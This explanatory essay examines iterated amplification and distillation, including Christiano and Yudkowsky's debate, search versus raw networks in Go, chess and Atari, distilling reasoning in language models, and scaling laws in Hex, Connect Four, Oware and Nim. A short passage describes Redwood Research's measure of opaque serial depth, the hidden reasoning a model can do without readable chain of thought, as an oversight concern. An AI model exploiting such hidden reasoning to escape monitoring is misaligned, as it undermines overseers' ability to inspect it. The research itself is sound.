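Christiano's definition allows a switch to a weaker model along the way. A simpler definition, which asked only whether repeatedly amplifying A ever matches C, would exclude this switch. The difference matters because the simpler relation isn't transitive, as another comment explained. Repeated amplification might take A past B, and B past C, without ever taking A past C. This can happen if B is weaker than A but responds better to amplification. For example, A might often get the right answer but be unable to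 explain it, while B is slightly weaker but writes out its steps so that other copies can build on them.

Distillation makes such a switch in every round, but it selects for a model that closely imitates the amplified model, not for the one that will amplify best. A better imitation might therefore lead to a lower stopping point. The simple recurrence can't capture this because it treats all models of equal strength as equivalent.

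An obstruction divides all policies into a lower set and an upper set, such that amplifying a policy from the lower set never produces one at least as good as any policy in the upper set. If some policy is unreachable, an obstruction exists. For example, in a game-playing system, a search that can't find the network's remaining errors creates an obstruction below perfect play.

Christiano gives an artificial example in which a person's brain contains a random yes-or-no answer for every string of bits, and the only way to learn an answer is to read the string to the person at one bit per second. If the amplification procedure lasts N seconds, no number of rounds will reveal the answers for strings longer than N bits. A more realistic worry is that some ideas are too complicated for any one copy to grasp. He imagines people who have never seen calculus trying to write a textbook on general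 relativity, each working for a single day. They might have to produce a correct book without any one of them understanding the subject.

### A threshold for continued progress

Christiano hopes there is a threshold of ability, which he has called universality, above which amplification can keep extending what a system can do without limit. This is roughly like the difference between a simple calculator and a computer, whose basic instructions are rich enough to carry out any computation given enough time and memory.

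The recurrence can also have a threshold, a starting strength below which the model gets weaker every round and above which it gets stronger. Suppose, in another invented example, that distillation always loses 300 points and amplification adds 30% of the model's strength. The threshold is then 1,000 points. A model that starts at 900 gains 270 points and loses 300 in the first round, while one that starts at 1,100 gains 330 and loses 300. In a game, the improvement must eventually stop because g must fall to zero at perfect play, but open-ended questions have no such obvious ceiling.

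Eliezer Yudkowsky challenged this idea in an exchange published by MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where he worked. He imagined a network that plays Go somewhat better if it runs for more steps. A second network learns to predict the first network's internal state after 100 steps, the program continues from there for another 200, and the cycle repeats. If running the original network longer would eventually stop improving its play, distillation only gets it to the same limit sooner. The training doesn't use wins or losses to correct the network's mistakes. In his view, amplification works only if the original system could become very capable given unlimited time.

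Christiano agreed that amplification can't do better than to "let the human think for arbitrarily long". He didn't think this was a strong objection, because he expected people to converge on good enough answers eventually, even if each had only a short time. Yudkowsky doubted it. He wasn't sure that any number of people of below-average intelligence, each living for one day, would ever invent the wheel. Christiano thought their disagreement was about how far thinking can be split into pieces, and he wanted to settle it with experiments on simple tasks.

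Yudkowsky's example shows that a stall is possible, but not how common stalls are. In Go, the search has a better limit than his imaginary network. Silver and Barreto note that Monte Carlo tree search converges on optimal play under mild assumptions if it keeps trying every move, because the rules determine the result of every finished line of play. An AlphaGo Zero that stopped below perfect play would be limited by its finite search and its network. For a person or a language model answering questions without a verifier, even unlimited thinking time might not be enough to reach correct answers.

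## Why does search keep an advantage that distillation cannot absorb?

Even if a network copied its own search perfectly, search with the improved network would usually outperform the network alone again in the next round. But the network alone may also stop improving while search still beats it. Limits of the network and flaws in its training data can both cause this, and a larger network would help with only some of these problems.

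### One position against every position

Search uses all its computation on the current position, while distillation has to fit the results of many searches into one set of weights. Researchers call this use of a network amortisation, because the computation happens once, in training, and the network then reuses the results with little further computation.

Sharing one set of weights has a cost. As an invented example, suppose a network can't tell apart a group of chess positions that differ only in where one pawn stands. A knight sacrifice wins in 10% of them and loses in the other 90%. The search checks each position separately and plays the sacrifice only where it works. The network has to give the sacrifice the same probability q in all of them, so its average training loss is

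−0.1 · log q − 0.9 · log(1 − q)

This is smallest when q is 0.1. The raw model plays its most probable move, so it never plays the sacrifice and misses a win in one position out of ten. More training won't help, because q is already at its best value. A network that could tell the positions apart would learn the right move for each.

Real games contain far too many positions for a network to memorise. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) used the chess engine Stockfish 16 to evaluate every legal move in about 530 million positions from human games, which took the equivalent of 24 years of continuous computation. Yet almost every new game reaches many positions outside that collection.

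### A fixed number of steps

A network takes the same number of steps for an easy position as for a hard one. One evaluation by AlphaGo Zero's 40-block network passes through about 80 layers in sequence. A search of 1,600 simulations can run the network 1,600 times, which gives up to 128,000 layers in sequence if the simulations run one after another. The extra depth matters for calculations in which each step needs the result of the last, such as following a long forced sequence of moves.

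Complexity theory gives a reason to doubt that any small, fixed amount of computation is enough. When chess and Go are extended to boards of any size, with suitable rules about repeated positions, the worst-case time needed to work out who wins provably grows exponentially with the size of the board.

But this proof doesn't show how large the gap between search and the network must be. It concerns the hardest positions on ever larger boards, whereas people play Go on a single size of board, for which an enormous table of correct moves exists in principle. It also limits search as much as the network, because 1,600 simulations are a fixed amount of computation too, so perfect play looks out of reach for both.

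Language models face the same limit each time they produce a token (a word or part of a word). A model that reasons in writing can carry out a much longer calculation, because each token it writes becomes input for the next pass through the network. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* builds on a 2026 proposal from Google DeepMind for measuring the longest chain of computation that a model can complete without passing through something people can read, such as written reasoning. Redwood, an AI safety organisation, wants AI companies to be open about how much hidden reasoning their models could do. The length of that longest chain also limits the reasoning that distillation could fit into an immediate answer.

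### Noisy targets and unfamiliar positions

Some of the distillation loss comes from the training data, because a short search sometimes picks a bad move by chance. With enough examples these random errors tend to average out, and a student can do better than its teacher. Luo, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving Loops for Visual Robotic Planning*, trained a robot-control system that plans by generating a video of the task and then working out the movements. It succeeded 44.2% of the time on 12 simulated tasks. A small policy distilled from it succeeded 49.2% of the time and ran faster. The margins of error overlap, so the student may not be better, but there is no sign that it performed worse.

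Averaging doesn't remove errors that are the same every time. When Stockfish finds a forced checkmate, it reports the number of moves to mate, but Ruoss and colleagues recorded all such positions as a 100% chance of winning. A network of any size trained on those labels couldn't learn from them that mate in three is quicker than mate in five. In winning positions, their network sometimes switched between plans and could end up drawing or even losing.

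The network may also reach positions in play that it rarely saw in training. AlphaGo Zero learned from games in which both sides searched. When its raw network plays without search, it makes mistakes that a searching player would avoid, and these can lead to unfamiliar positions where it is more likely to make another mistake. Expert iteration should reduce this problem because it takes its training positions from the raw network's own games.

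An experiment with MuZero suggests that a network can be unreliable in unfamiliar positions. Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020, *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*) replaced the usual search in trained agents with one that tries every move in turn, including moves to which the network gives a low probability. Performance collapsed, even when the search used the real game instead of MuZero's learned model of it. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, trying each of the five possible actions once and taking the one with the highest estimated value was much worse than using the network without search. This is probably because the value estimates were poor for positions that the agent seldom reached in training.

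### Go and Atari

In 2017, Thomas Anthony asked Silver how the raw network and the search compared as training went on, but the question went unanswered. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, including Silver, 2019) partly answers it with tests of MuZero using different amounts of search at many points in training. In Go, longer searches gave a large improvement, and this advantage persisted throughout training. The fully trained network had learned from searches of about 0.1 seconds, but it continued to play better as search time increased to 10 seconds.

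The results were very different in 57 Atari games, where MuZero trained with 50 simulations per move. Its scores rose slightly as simulations increased to about 100, then levelled off and eventually fell a little. It already played well with a single simulation, which amounts to using the raw policy. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that the raw policy had absorbed the benefits of search by the end of training.

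Hamrick and colleagues, including Anthony, compared MuZero agents with and without search at play time on eight tasks. All the agents used search during training. The last column shows how much of the score remained without search at play time, counting an untrained network's score as zero.

| Task | With search | Without search | Score kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot (swinging up a two-part pendulum) | 620 | 203 | 33% |
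| 9×9 Go (games won against an amateur-level program) | 72% | 40% | 56% |
| Humanoid (making a simulated body stand) | 788 | 692 | 88% |
| Sokoban (puzzles solved) | 97% | 85% | 88% |
| Ms. Pacman | 45,347 | 41,960 | 92% |
| Cheetah (making a simulated animal run) | 886 | 840 | 95% |
| Minipacman | 310 | 300 | 97% |
| Hero | 29,917 | 29,970 | 100% |

In most of these tasks, search was far more useful for training than for playing. Agents that trained with very little search reached a median of 47% of the full agent's score, while agents that searched throughout training but not in play reached 90%. The network had therefore absorbed about four fifths of the improvement. It absorbed much less in Go, where searching during play raised the win rate against the same opponent from 40% to 72%. By the Elo formula, that is a gain of about 234 points, even on a small board with only 150 simulations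 per move.

The need for careful planning doesn't fully predict which tasks lose the most without search. In Sokoban, where a wrong push can make the puzzle impossible, the raw network kept 88% of the score. In Acrobot, a pendulum task with no such puzzle, it lost two thirds. The network's fixed number of layers may explain some of the gap in Go, but it seems unlikely to explain the gap in Acrobot.

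Schrittwieser and colleagues thought that search helped less in Atari because MuZero's learned model was less accurate there, making longer searches more likely to go wrong. Hamrick and colleagues tested a version of this idea by letting trained agents search with the real simulator. The median improvement was only about two percentage points, even with 625 simulations. Ms. Pacman's score more than doubled, but the simulator also gave the agent information it couldn't normally see, such as when the ghosts would stop being edible. An inaccurate model may therefore be an important limit in some games, but it doesn't explain why search helps so little in others, such as Hero, where the real simulator brought no benefit.

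A small gap doesn't mean the network has mastered the task either. MuZero finished below the human testers in six of the 57 Atari games. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the player has to do many things right before scoring any points, it scored 0, while the testers averaged 4,753. The agent almost never found a reward, so search gave the network nothing useful to learn.

### Chess without search

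Ruoss and colleagues tested how much of a strong chess engine they could distil into a network in a single step. Their largest network was a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, with 270 million parameters (adjustable weights) and 16 layers. It predicts how good each legal move is and plays the one it rates highest, without looking at possible replies. Its teacher was Stockfish, given 50 milliseconds for each legal move, or about 1.5 seconds per position. They then held a tournament that included the network and several other programs.

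| Player | Search | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish 16, 1.5 seconds per position | Yes | 2,935 |
| Leela Chess Zero, 400 simulations | Yes | 2,858 |
| Stockfish 16, 50 milliseconds per legal move (the teacher) | Yes | 2,711 |
| AlphaZero, 400 simulations | Yes | 2,470 |
| Leela Chess Zero, value network | No | 2,418 |
| Transformer, 270 million parameters | No | 2,299 |
| Leela Chess Zero, policy network | No | 2,292 |
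| Transformer, 136 million parameters | No | 2,259 |
| Transformer, 9 million parameters | No | 2,025 |
| AlphaZero, value network | No | 1,992 |
| AlphaZero, policy network | No | 1,777 |

(Leela Chess Zero is an open-source program based on AlphaZero. The players that use only a value network compare the positions after each legal move, so they look one move ahead.)

The largest transformer finished 412 rating points below its teacher, so it should score about 8.5% against that teacher. The network still reached a rating of 2,895 in fast games against people on the chess site Lichess, a level that Ruoss and colleagues describe as grandmaster.

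The network's rating against other programs on the same site was only 2,299. People often resign lost positions, so the network doesn't have to finish the game, and programs may exploit its occasional tactical mistakes more reliably. Ratings may also not be comparable between the two groups of players. The result against people is encouraging for distillation, but it doesn't show that the network would beat the best human players when they have hours to think.

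The lack of search explains only part of the 412 points. The network receives the current position but not the earlier moves, so it can't detect when a position is about to occur for the third time, which allows a draw. Ruoss and colleagues added a check for this. They also let Stockfish choose the move when the network rated its top five moves as near-certain wins and Stockfish's evaluation agreed. The player in the table had this little outside help, so the network alone might have finished lower.

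### Which kinds of reasoning can a language model absorb?

Yu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Distilling System 2 into System 1*, tested distillation on Llama-2-70B-chat, a language model that was fairly weak for its time. The model first answered questions with a slower method, such as rephrasing the question before answering it. For tasks with a single short answer, they kept only answers that stayed consistent across repeated attempts or small changes to the question. They then discarded the intermediate text and trained the same model to give the remaining answers directly, without using any known correct answers.

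| Task | Slower method | Direct answer before training | With slower method | Direct answer after distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joining the last letters of several words | Rephrase the question | 30.0% | 44.5% | 98.0% |
| Tracking a coin through a series of flips | Rephrase the question | 56.1% | 77.2% | 75.7% |
| Trivia questions that include a biased opinion | Rewrite the question without the bias | 51.6% | 76.0% | 81.3% |

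Distillation also worked for a method in which a model judges other models' answers by splitting the evaluation into parts and combining the results, but it failed on complex maths problems that required step-by-step reasoning.

Much of the improvement that seems to put the student far ahead of its teacher, at 98%, came from practice on consistent answers, without any help from rephrasing. When Yu and colleagues trained the model on its own direct answers, filtered for consistency in the same way, it reached 69.5%, which is more than half of the gain. Filtering mattered too, because distilling the slower method without it gave 87.5%. The coin task is better evidence that the model absorbed the slower method, since training on its own direct answers left it at 54.5%, slightly worse than before.

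The successful methods mostly change how the model reads a question. A long maths problem is different, because each line may depend on the result of the line before. This difference fits the idea that a fixed number of layers limits what distillation can absorb. But Yu and colleagues tested only one model, and a larger network or a different way of training might have done better. They mention a method by Deng and colleagues that removes the reasoning steps gradually during training, which works much better than removing them all at once but still not as well as written reasoning.

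More recently, *General Decision Models* (2026) trained a model to match its own probabilities on questions with a fixed set of possible answers. The model reasons at length, and training then makes its probabilities for the first token of a direct answer match those it gave each option at the end of that reasoning. These targets seem unusually reliable. On the public questions of a benchmark called JevBench, reasoning corrected all but one of the errors in Qwen3.8-27B's direct answers and made none of its correct answers wrong. But reliable targets don't shorten the calculation that the model has to fit into a single pass.

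### How much can models do without writing?

Researchers have also measured how much language models can do without written reasoning, also called chain of thought (CoT). They use a time horizon, which is how long people need for tasks that a model gets right half the time. Redwood Research's *Measuring no CoT math time horizon*, from December 2025, put Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 3.5 minutes on fairly easy maths problems and found that the horizon was doubling every nine months. The human times are uncertain because they are the model's own estimates of how long a typical entrant in a US school maths competition would take.

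Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* later covered several subjects and found doubling times of between 246 and 387 days. It compares these with the 182 days that METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, found for software tasks with written reasoning. Over two years, the horizon would grow by a factor of 16 at METR's rate and by a factor of about four to eight at the slower rates. Redwood says the two trends separated after GPT-4 because most of the progress since then has come from written reasoning.

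The gap in language models has been widening if the comparison is fair, but the two sets of tasks are very different. Software tasks let a model run programs and correct its mistakes, while Redwood's questions require an immediate answer, and some test factual recall. The trends also don't measure how much of the gap distillation could close, because they don't compare models before and after developers try to distil their reasoning. A developer whose customers use models that reason in writing may have little incentive to improve the answers those models give without reasoning.

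Models sometimes fail at tasks so simple that the number of layers is unlikely to be the cause. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reported that GPT-5.5, without written reasoning, couldn't reliably count down while replacing multiples of seven with another word. There are only 14 multiples of seven below 100, and a network could easily store them. The commenter thought such failures were becoming less common as models grew. This is one informal report, but it suggests some of the gap comes from skills that models haven't practised.

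### Would a larger network close the gap?

In the chess results, larger networks played better. Going from 9 million to 136 million parameters added 234 Elo points, or about 60 points per doubling. The next doubling, to 270 million, added 40 points, plus or minus about 20. At 40 to 60 points per doubling, the network would need to be about 100 to 1,300 times larger to match its teacher. This is a very rough extrapolation from three networks, and the gains may keep shrinking. Larger networks also need more data. With positions from only 10,000 games, networks of 7 million parameters or more began to memorise the examples.

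A better design may close some of the 412-point gap without a larger network. Ruoss and colleagues report that the developers of Leela Chess Zero have built transformers of similar size that play better than the ones Ruoss and colleagues trained, and with less computation, because the Leela design is adapted to chess. The gap is therefore not a limit on what a network with 270 million parameters can learn.

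It is harder to tell whether more layers would help. Ruoss and colleagues compared small networks with the same number of parameters but different numbers of layers. The networks solved 79.5% of a set of chess puzzles with eight layers, 81.3% with 16, and 79.5% with 32. But keeping the number of parameters the same meant making the deeper networks narrower, so the comparison doesn't show the effect of adding layers without reducing width.

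Leela Chess Zero's value network is rated 2,418 without tree search, only 52 points below AlphaZero with 400 simulations, so a later network has recovered nearly all of the advantage that search gave an earlier one. But search still adds 440 points to Leela's value network, not much less than the 478 it adds to AlphaZero's. The raw model can therefore improve a great deal while the gap between it and the same model with search hardly shrinks. The two programs differ in training as well as in their networks, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of network size. Whether a distilled model can become superhuman depends more on the raw model's own strength than on the size of the gap.

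Of the limits that a larger network could remove, limited capacity has the clearest support from the chess results. Stockfish's missing mate distances and the moves left out of the input also affected the chess transformer, but a larger network wouldn't fix either problem. The evidence that the number of layers is a limit is more indirect and comes mainly from the failure to distil complex maths.

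If such a limit exists, adding layers would only postpone it. Suppose a network needs two layers for each step of a calculation. With 100 layers it can do 50 steps before it answers, and with 200 it can do 100. The 100-layer network could do 1,000 steps without retraining if it wrote its reasoning down. Distillation can still absorb a long calculation if the network learns a shortcut. In Christiano and colleagues' reshuffling problem, for example, repeated doubling reaches 64 shuffles in six steps. Where no shortcut exists, a model that can keep writing will have an advantage over any network with a fixed number of layers.

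## How does the stopping point move with the size of the game and the network?

A larger network should lose less in distillation and so stop at a higher level, while a larger game should leave the same network further from perfect play. Measuring these effects requires many complete training runs on a game whose perfect play is known. Go is a poor choice because each run takes a lot of compute and perfect play is unknown. Small board games need little enough compute to train on hundreds of times, and computers have solved some of them.

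### Hex from 3×3 to 9×9

Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained about 200 AlphaZero-style models to play Hex on seven board sizes, from 3×3 to 9×9, with networks of varying depth and width. He saved about 2,800 snapshots during training and rated them by their results in games. He gave a rating of zero to MoHex, an older Hex program that plays perfectly on boards this small, so a rating of −500 means 500 Elo points below perfect play.

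In each training run, the model plays no better than chance for a while, then improves quickly, then levels off at a strength that depends on the size of its network. These plateaus are close to a controlled measurement of the stopping point. But the players used search, so the plateaus show where the amplified model stopped improving, and the raw model may have stopped at a lower level.

Jones then took the best rating that any run reached for each amount of training computation. On every board, this frontier is flat at first, climbs steadily, and then flattens at perfect play. During the climb, ten times as much computation adds about 500 Elo points, whatever the board size. Each step up in board size multiplies the computation needed for perfect play by about seven, and the computation needed to improve on random play at all by about four.

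The frontier rises past the plateaus of the smaller networks because larger networks reach higher levels of play. A plateau below perfect play on these boards was therefore a limit of the individual network, and a larger network with more training could exceed it.

To explain the slope, Jones offers a toy model in which each player draws as many random numbers as its computation allows, and the highest number wins. A player with twice its opponent's computation draws two thirds of all the numbers, so it wins two thirds of the time. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) gives the same rate for AI agents that make repeated independent attempts at a task, exactly 400 Elo points per tenfold increase in computation. The slope in Hex is a little steeper, at 500 points per tenfold increase. Doubling the computation there gives an expected score of about 70%, so training in Hex did somewhat better than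 drawing more random numbers.

### What two more rows and columns would cost

Suppose, as an invented example, that a model on a 9×9 board starts to improve after 1 unit of computation and reaches perfect play after 1,000. By Jones's factors, a model on an 11×11 board, two sizes larger, would start to improve after 4 × 4 = 16 units and reach perfect play after 7 × 7 × 1,000 = 49,000.

| Computation | 9×9 board | 11×11 board |
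|---|---|---|
| 10 units | 1,000 points below perfect play | No better than random |
| 1,000 units | Perfect play | 845 points below perfect play |
| 49,000 units | Perfect play | Perfect play |

A player 845 points below perfect play should win about one game in 130 against a perfect opponent. The first row matters more for Ord's suggestion that the ladder might fail at the first step. After 10 units on the larger board, the learning curve is flat, and a developer might conclude that the method doesn't work there, although it would start working at 16 units. A flat start can therefore mean too little computation, and larger problems need more computation before learning begins.

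If these factors held from 9×9 to 19×19, the size of a Go board, the computation for perfect play would grow by a factor of 7^10, or about 280 million, and the computation for the first improvement by a factor of about a million. Jones found that results on smaller boards could predict those on larger ones, and that the errors shrank as he included more boards. But he tested this only up to 9×9, and a small error in the factor becomes a large one after ten steps. If the factor for perfect play were six instead of seven, the total would be about 60 million.

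### Trading training for search

Jones also varied how much the trained models searched when they played. For every tenfold increase in training computation, a model needed about one fifteenth as much search to play equally well, until it was evaluating one position per move. For example, a model that needed 450 positions per move would need 30 with ten times the training computation and two with a hundred times.

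Once extra training has replaced the search, the raw model plays as well as an earlier amplified model did, which is what Ord's proposal for language models requires. Whether this saves compute overall depends on how much people use the model. Increasing training compute tenfold adds nine times the original amount and cuts search compute by 14/15. Total compute falls once search with the original model would have used more than about 9.6 times the compute used to train it.

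The trade-off may be less favourable to search in larger games. In *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, Braun (2026) trained a chess program from random play in 2.5 days on one machine with eight graphics processors. He then tested the finished 6.3-million-parameter network against Stockfish.

| Positions searched per move | Elo rating | Gain over previous row |
|---|---|---|
| None (raw network) | 1,658 | |
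| 100 | 2,456 | 798 |
| 1,000 | 2,925 | 469 |
| 10,000 | 3,114 | 189 |
| 100,000 | 3,251 | 137 |

In Hex, ten times the training adds 500 points and can replace fifteen times the search, which implies that ten times the search adds about 425 points. Braun's chess program gained about that much when its search grew from 100 to 1,000 positions, but much less beyond that. A fixed exchange rate between training and search is therefore unlikely to hold across the whole range in chess. Two and a half days of training also came nowhere near replacing the search, since the raw network was still 1,593 points below the version with the most search.

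### Power laws in Connect Four and Pentago

Neumann and Gros (2022) measured the effect of network size more directly in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*. They trained AlphaZero models on Connect Four and on Pentago, in which players try to line up five marbles and rotate a quarter of the board after every move. Their networks were simple and tiny by current standards, with 4 to 256 units per layer. Each model trained for 10,000 steps with 300 simulations per move, and they repeated every run six times. The final tournaments included 1,326 Connect Four models and 714 Pentago models.

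They convert an Elo rating R into a playing strength γ = 10^(R/400), so that player i has an expected score of γ_i/(γ_i + γ_j) against player j. In both games, strength grows as a power of the number of parameters N when training is long enough, and as a power of training computation C when the network has the best size for that computation:

γ ∝ N^0.88 and γ ∝ C^0.55

The first exponent is 0.87 in Pentago. Doubling the network multiplies its strength by 2^0.88, or 1.84, a gain of 106 Elo points and an expected score of 65% against the smaller network. That is about twice the 40 to 60 points per doubling in the chess transformers. The exponent for computation corresponds to 220 Elo points per tenfold increase, less than half the slope in Hex. Neumann and Gros don't know why Hex is so much steeper, but they mention that the games differ and that Jones made his networks deeper as well as wider.

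The plateaus rose with network size until they neared perfect play. In Connect Four, the largest networks came within ten Elo points of a program that solves the game exactly. In Pentago, the largest networks approached a benchmark player that used four terabytes of stored perfect moves for the first part of the game. Neither game shows a stopping point below perfect play that a larger network couldn't raise.

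The exponent was almost identical when Neumann and Gros rated the models only on games against a range of weaker players, which they made by adding randomness to the Connect Four solver. They ran this check because all the models learned in similar ways, so ratings from games among them might mislead.

Training loss would have been a much worse guide. On randomly generated Connect Four positions with known solutions, the error in the networks' value estimates fell and then rose as network size increased, even though the larger networks played better. Random positions differ from those in good games, but a developer who watched only this error could wrongly conclude that progress had ended.

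### Was AlphaGo Zero's network too small?

The two power laws also give the best network size for a given amount of computation. If N^0.88 and C^0.55 must grow in proportion, then N grows as C^(0.55/0.88), or about C^0.62. With ten times the computation, the network should be about 4.2 times as large and train on about 2.4 times as many positions.

A network of the best size for a given amount of computation is still improving when that computation runs out. Training it to its plateau would give a better player, but a larger network could reach the same strength with less computation, so an efficient developer would rarely train a network long enough to see it stop improving.

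By this rule, AlphaGo Zero's network was too small for the computation DeepMind spent on it, perhaps by a factor of up to 100. Neumann and Gros see a sign of this in the long, nearly flat end of its learning curve. The network's small size is therefore another possible reason for the slowdown in the 40-day run, besides the falling learning rate. If so, DeepMind could have trained a stronger player in the same 40 days with a larger network.

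The estimate is weak evidence about Go because it extrapolates a rule from tiny networks on small boards to a much deeper network of a different type. Larger networks also take longer to evaluate each position. When Neumann and Gros gave all their Connect Four models the same computation per move, the largest ones stopped benefiting from their size because they could evaluate fewer positions.

### When larger networks got worse

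In Oware, an African game in which players sow seeds around 12 pits and capture some of them, the same method produced stronger play as network size increased up to a point, then weaker play. Neumann and Gros (2024), in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, found the same reversal in checkers. At least in Oware, the models hadn't reached perfect play, since models trained with different settings achieved higher ratings. A larger network can represent every strategy that a smaller one can, so the decline must come from training.

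Their explanation starts with how often each position occurs. In a game with seven choices per turn, each position one move in occurs in a seventh of random games, and each position two moves in occurs in a forty-ninth. Opening positions are therefore by far the most common. In Connect Four and Pentago, a position's frequency is roughly proportional to 1/n, where n is its rank from most to least common, a pattern known as Zipf's law.

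Oware and checkers don't follow this pattern because captures clear pieces from the board. Checkers has only 992 arrangements of two kings, and Oware has only 1,728 ways to place three seeds, which means many different games end in the same few positions. In Oware, the 160 or so most common positions are all openings. Among the less common positions, more than 80% are from late in the game.

Neumann and Gros suggest that this harms large networks in four steps:

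1. Networks learn common positions first. A small network has room for little more than the openings, while a large one goes on to learn thousands of late positions.
2. As play improves, the correct values of opening positions change. An opening that led to a draw between beginners may be a win between experts. Late positions keep nearly the same values, because the result is already decided.
3. The network has to learn the openings again, but changing targets can leave some of its units permanently inactive, so it now has less capacity.
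4. The small network is wrong about most of what it knew, so training pushes it to relearn the openings. The large network is still right about its many late positions, and may settle there without recovering the openings.

The large network loses more than it gains from this. Search can work out a nearly empty board by trying every line of play, so the network's knowledge of late positions adds little, but in the opening, search depends on the network's judgement.

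### How good is the evidence for forgetting?

The measurements support part of this account well. In Oware, larger networks predicted results better in late positions but worse in early ones. As the largest network trained, its error on late positions kept falling, but its error on early positions fell at first and rose again towards the end, so it lost some of what it had learned about openings.

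The cause is much less certain, and Neumann and Gros call their mechanism hypothetical. The most direct test, removing late turns from the training data, didn't solve the problem. They respond that late positions may only partly match what the networks learn too well. The evidence from checkers is also weaker, because late positions become common more gradually there.

The fourth step also counts all positions equally, although common positions appear more often in training. If the nth most common position appears with frequency proportional to 1/n, the 150 most common of 10,000 positions account for about 57% of all visits. A large network that was wrong about the openings would then have a high average error too, and training would push it strongly to relearn them. The mechanism therefore works only if late positions make up a larger share of visits than in this simple calculation, or if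 the loss of capacity is severe.

When Neumann and Gros first saw the problem in Oware in 2022, they explained it differently. Their program gave the network the number of seeds in each pit as an integer, while the other games used only zeros and ones. It also lacked the test matches that AlphaGo Zero used to screen new networks. In a separate toy problem, large networks failed in the same way until Neumann and Gros added such matches. The two explanations are compatible, since test matches could stop a network that has forgotten its openings from producing the next round of data. But they suggest different remedies, and the 2024 study doesn't distinguish between them.

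If the frequency of late positions causes the stall, Go and chess should be less vulnerable, because a game of Go usually ends with a crowded board and checkmate can come with many pieces left.

### Do the curves hold with more computation?

Nobody appears to have repeated either study directly in 2025 or 2026. The nearest follow-up, *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (Zheng, Lyle and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026), tested whether such curves can predict much larger runs. Its agents played two single-player video games, Starpilot and Craftax, without search, so the experiment tests the extrapolation but has no amplification step. To get Elo ratings without opponents, Zheng and colleagues compared agents' scores on the same 1,024 game levels and counted the higher score as a win.

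Elo rose steadily with computation in both games. The fitted lines predicted the rating at ten times the computation to within about 45 points. At a hundred times the computation, both agents were rated about 80 points below the prediction. That error is small over such a range, but it is in the same direction in both games, so the gains may have begun to shrink.

| Game | Elo points per tenfold training computation | Expected score with twice the computation |
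|---|---|---|
| Hex (Jones) | 500 | 70% |
| Connect Four and Pentago (Neumann and Gros) | 220 | 59% |
| Oware (Neumann and Gros) | 148 | 56% |
| Starpilot (Zheng and colleagues) | 241 | 60% |
| Craftax (Zheng and colleagues) | 224 | 60% |

The slopes differ by a factor of more than three, so the slope from one game is a poor predictor of the slope in another. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) points out that even a constant Elo gain per tenfold increase is a power law in playing strength, but the exponent has to be estimated separately for each game.

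Craftax also had a reversal, but it was temporary. A larger network was ahead of a smaller one at 10^14 operations, behind at 3 × 10^14, and ahead again at 10^15. Zheng and colleagues think the agents were replacing their skill at fighting enemies with a more rewarding one, finding the way into a dungeon. The smaller network adapted sooner because it could play more games with the same computation. Neumann and Gros's Oware models were still improving when training ended, so longer training might also have removed some of the decline in Oware, but the growing error on opening positions makes a full recovery less likely.

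A larger network doesn't always help in practice. Braun started with a small chess network and successfully switched to a medium one during training, but a limited attempt to continue with a still larger network brought no clear gain. The larger network first had to catch up with a competent player, and the run may have been too short for it to move ahead.

In Hex, Connect Four and Pentago, the stopping point rose with the size of the network until play was perfect or close to it. The number of squares on the board doesn't fully determine how hard perfect play is to learn. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) reports results for a game where both players always have the same moves available. AlphaZero found a winning move on every winning turn of its sample games on a 10×10 board, but matched perfect play only 60.9% of the time on a smaller 9×10 board. None of the board-game studies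 compared their plateaus with the best human players, so they don't show how often training would stall below human level.

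## Which games with nothing hidden could stop the climb early?

Nim is the clearest example of a game in which both players see everything and the climb has still stalled below the best human play. Players take turns removing one or more counters from a single heap, and whoever takes the last counter wins. Anyone who learns a short rule can play perfectly with pencil and paper, but an AlphaZero-style program failed to learn good play with only seven heaps.

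### The winning rule in Nim

The rule uses binary numbers, which write each heap as a sum of fours, twos and ones. For heaps of 3, 4 and 5:

| Heap | Fours | Twos | Ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Number of 1s in the column | 2 | 1 | 2 |

A position is balanced if every column contains an even number of 1s. The player to move loses from a balanced position if the opponent plays perfectly, and can win from any other position by making it balanced. Here only the twos column has an odd number of 1s. Of the 12 legal moves, the only winning one is to take two counters from the heap of 3, which leaves the balanced position 1, 4 and 5.

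The rule works because every move changes exactly one heap, which makes at least one column odd if the position was balanced. The opponent therefore can never leave a balanced position, and the first player can always restore the balance. If the opponent reduces the 5 to 2, for example, reducing the 4 to 3 leaves 1, 3 and 2, which is balanced. The empty board is balanced too, so the player who keeps restoring the balance takes the last counter.

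### Why self-play struggles with parity

Playing Nim well requires working out parity, which means whether a number is odd or even. If one digit in a column of 20 is missing, the other 19 give no clue whether the total is odd. *Impartial Games* (Zhou and Riis, 2022) contrasts this with chess and Go, where seeing part of the board usually gives some idea of who is ahead. A network can therefore improve at chess by learning one useful pattern at a time, while in Nim a pattern that leaves out one heap may be useless.

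Small errors also add up quickly. Suppose a network reads each of 20 digits correctly 95% of the time, with independent errors. It gets the parity right only when it makes an even number of errors, which happens about 56% of the time, only slightly better than a coin toss.

Self-play puts many wrong labels in the training data, because the program labels each position with the result of the game and weak players often lose from winning positions. Zhou and Riis (2023), in *Exploring Parity Challenges in Reinforcement Learning through Curriculum Learning with Noisy Labels*, found that a modest share of wrong labels could leave a network no better than chance at determining the parity of moderately long strings.

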